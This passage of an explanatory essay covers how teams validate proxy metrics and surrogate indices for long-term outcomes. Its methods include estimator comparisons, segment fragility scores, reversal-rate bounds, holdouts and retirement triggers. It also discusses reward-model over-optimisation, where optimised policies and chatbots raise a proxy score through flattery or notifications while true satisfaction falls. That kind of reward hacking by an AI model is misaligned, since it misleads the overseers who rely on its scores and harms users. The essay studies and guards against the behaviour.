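Another easy check is to predict the same effect in several ways. Athey and colleagues used three methods on the same data: the index, a reweighting of the historical sample, and a combination of the two. In theory, all three estimate the same quantity even if surrogacy and comparability are false. With twelve quarters of data, the estimated gains in earnings were $249, $307 and $309. The spread must come from chance or badly fitting models, so a team that had tried only the index would have been too confident in its accuracy.

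A team can also vary the surrogates, for example by building one index from viewing, one from return visits and one from survey answers. If two predict gains of 4 and 3 points and the third predicts a loss of 2, at least one is wrong. If all three predict a gain, they may still share a bias, such as the one from free time. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures are likely to fail for different reasons, as with viewing and a question about regret.

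The fitting method also matters. On the GAIN data, extra kinds of measure improved Lal and colleagues' ridge regression but not ordinary regression. So when adding surrogates changes a prediction, the reason may be an unstable regression rather than a missing cause.

Once late outcomes start to arrive, a team can compare each index with an estimate that does not assume surrogacy. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect directly from the late outcome, then choose the surrogate-based estimate with the lowest estimated mean squared error (variance plus squared bias). Suppose the direct estimate is +1 with a standard error of 2. One index gives +1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, and another gives +6 with a standard error of 0.4. The second is more precise, but it is so far from the direct estimate that this method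 would favour the first.

If the late outcome is missing for some people, the direct estimate requires its own assumption that, among people in the same arm with the same characteristics and surrogate values, those who answered the survey resemble those who did not. This is a strong assumption when the response rate is 2 per cent.

### Checks by user segment

An average can hide groups for whom the proxy points the wrong way. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a routine check for this, which scores a proxy on past experiments:

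score = 0.6C + 0.2A + 0.2(1 − F).

C is the correlation between effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A is the share of experiments in which both effects had the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect. Amudala tried the score on two public datasets.

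| | Criteo (advertising) | KuaiRec (short videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 million observations | 7,176 users |
| Simulated experiments | 50 | 30 |
| Score of the best proxy | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Fragility rate | 13% | 68% |
| Launch decisions that matched the long-term outcome | 100% | 97% |

The agreement on decisions is much weaker evidence for the proxy than it looks, because a rule of launching everything would have scored the same. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments.

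The advertising experiments are also random slices of a single trial, so they all test the same treatment and their true effects do not differ. The correlation of 0.42 between proxy and outcome effects therefore comes from shared noise, which the placebo test would detect. The score was low for one proxy, the rate at which playback stalls, because that proxy was wrong in every advertising experiment. But the team could make it right in all of them by reversing its sign.

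The fragility rate is also flawed because it compares each segment's proxy with the outcome for everyone. In the earlier example of drama and documentaries, the drama lovers watched more and were more satisfied, so the proxy was right about them. *PROXIMA* would still flag them because average satisfaction fell. Amudala defends the comparison by arguing that a company makes one launch decision for everybody, but a team that wants to know where its proxy fails should compare proxy and outcome within each segment.

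It also has to allow for chance. Suppose a change helps all users equally, and the overall gain in the proxy is 3 standard errors above zero. In each of 12 equal segments, the gain is then only 0.87 standard errors on average, and 19 per cent of segments will show a loss by chance. Amudala doesn't correct for this, and also acknowledges that simulated experiments cannot replace a company's own. Checking segments is sound, but these results don't show that the score can tell a good proxy from a bad one. No such check can find a failure in a group the team has not thought to define.

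### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a team has run 20 independent long experiments, and the proxy and long-term satisfaction have never moved in opposite directions. If the true rate of such reversals is p, the chance of seeing none in 20 experiments is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 14 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the team can only rule out reversal rates above that.

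| Long experiments without a reversal | Highest rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 experiments, dividing 3 by the number of experiments gives nearly the same limit. One reversal in 20 experiments would raise the limit from 14 to 22 per cent.

These figures hold only if every reversal would have been visible. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies' validations often have little statistical power. If each experiment had only a 50 per cent chance of revealing a real reversal, 20 experiments showing no reversal would be compatible with a reversal rate of 28 per cent.

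The experiments must also be independent, and ten versions of one notification test are closer to one experiment than to ten. Netflix's comparison of two-week and two-month results covered 1,098 test arms, but the index showed a significant effect in only about 148 of them, which leaves a much smaller usable sample. Even if all 148 had been independent gains, finding no significant losses later would still be consistent with a loss rate of 2 per cent. These limits also don't apply to policies unlike the changes already tested.

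### Measuring over-optimisation

The direct test of the optimisation claim is to train on the proxy, increase the pressure in steps, and measure the true outcome at each one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised a chatbot against each proxy, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

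The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Best-of-n sampling means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at the starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this.

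| Distance d | Answers drawn (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Larger proxy models and more training comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance, and it had much the same effect as stopping early.

In 2026, Sharma and colleagues found little change in disempowering answers when an Anthropic preference model picked the best of 32, but that is a distance of only 1.6 on the curve. Reinforcement learning can go considerably further, so the test is reassuring about mild selection but doesn't show what heavier training on the same model would do. The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained in 2025 did go past the curve's peak.

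A gold reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people because its standards stay fixed, whereas a chatbot can flatter people or change what they want. Gao and colleagues measured how a proxy diverges from the gold model it imitates, but their measurements would miss any harm that the gold model rewards.

Limits on distance have worked better in some experiments than in others. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on the chi-squared distance protected the true reward in all five of their simulated settings when they used the best penalty strength for each. Finding that strength requires knowing the true reward, which is available in a simulation but not to a streaming service.

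A team can partly test the proxy by training, say, four policies with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model, and giving each to a small random group. If a policy has a higher proxy score but lower satisfaction than the one before, that is a sign of failure. The team should then keep the last policy before the decline and confirm the result on new people to avoid the winner's curse. If satisfaction takes six months to measure, this test does too. Passing it supports the proxy only for the model and the distances from it that the team tried.

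### Finding out how a policy earns its score

A team can sometimes expose a failure sooner by finding out what produces the higher score. The weekly notifications are an example of what a participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop called metric gaming. In the invented figures, they raised returns on day 7 from 40 to 80 per cent without changing activity on day 60.

An ordinary A/B test of the reminders would show a large gain in the proxy. The team could instead turn them off for a random tenth of the people using the new policy. If that group's day-7 return rate drops back to 40 per cent, the gain came from the reminders and the historical relation no longer applies. This test takes a week. By day 60, the team could also see the relation weaken. Previously, 60 per cent of people who returned on day 7 were active on day 60. If the reminders bring back a random selection of people who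 would not otherwise have returned, that share falls to 40 per cent.

The same approach works for autoplay, artwork or a chatbot's compliments. The team disables one feature at a time and measures how much of the proxy gain disappears. If the gain remains after every removal, it is more likely to come from better recommendations, although the policy may still be using something nobody thought to remove.

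As a preventive measure, Shi and Knox recommend using proxies so varied that a system could satisfy them all only by doing roughly what its designers want, but they do not test the idea. Adding activity on days 10 and 13 would not help here, because more notifications would raise those figures too. Asking users whether their last visit was worthwhile would provide a proxy that is harder to raise with notifications.

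### Holdouts and rules for retiring a proxy

A proxy that passes every test can still go out of date. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires some long experiments, which may include holdouts for a whole team or product.

If a streaming service keeps a permanent holdout of members on a policy from two years ago, that policy will handle new titles badly, and the comparison will increasingly measure the effect of the policy's age. It would be better to retrain the holdout's policy on current data and the current catalogue, but with the old reward. The two groups would then differ only in the reward and its effects.

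Holdouts take engineering time and deprive some people of improvements. A rough calculation shows when depriving them is justified. Suppose a service has 10 million members and keeps 1 per cent of them on the old reward for a year. The new reward makes everyone else either better or worse off by the same amount. If it does harm, the holdout reveals this after six months. Without the holdout, the harm would last the full year.

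- If the new reward is good, 100,000 people miss a year of benefit.
- If it is bad, those 100,000 people avoid a year of harm and the other 9.9 million avoid half a year.

The holdout's expected benefits and drawbacks are equal when the chance of harm is about 2 per cent. A clean record of 20 experiments cannot rule out a rate of 14 per cent, so on these assumptions the holdout is worth running. This argument does not justify withholding a fix for a harm the company already knows about.

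The holdout must also be large enough to detect the harm. With behaviour recorded for all 100,000 people, the service would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.009 standard deviations. If only 2 per cent of them answered a satisfaction survey, the change would have to be 0.06 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, larger than many of the effects in the chatbot trials. To detect a change of 0.02, the service would need about 20,000 answers, so it would help to pay people in the holdout and a matching random sample of other members to reply.

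A team should decide in advance what would make it drop the proxy, since it is easy to explain away one bad result after another. For instance, it could publish a 95 per cent range with every long-term prediction, allowing for error in both the prediction and the later measurement. Over ten independent experiments, a sound proxy has a 40 per cent chance of at least one result falling outside its range, but only about a 1 per cent chance of three or more. The team would therefore investigate after one miss and drop the proxy after three.

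Ten long experiments may take years, so the team also needs triggers that work faster. It could suspend further training on the proxy when

- the new policy moves further from the reference policy than any policy the team has tested
- most of the gain disappears when the team switches off a single feature, such as notifications
- people give low ratings to the items that the proxy scores highest
- people with the same proxy score have become less satisfied than they were under the reference policy.

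The response should depend on the cause. If people's habits have changed, refitting the weights on recent data may be enough. If the policy has learned to exploit the proxy, it may learn to exploit the new weights too. In that case, before training again, the team should return to the last policy that passed a long test and replace the exploited signal.
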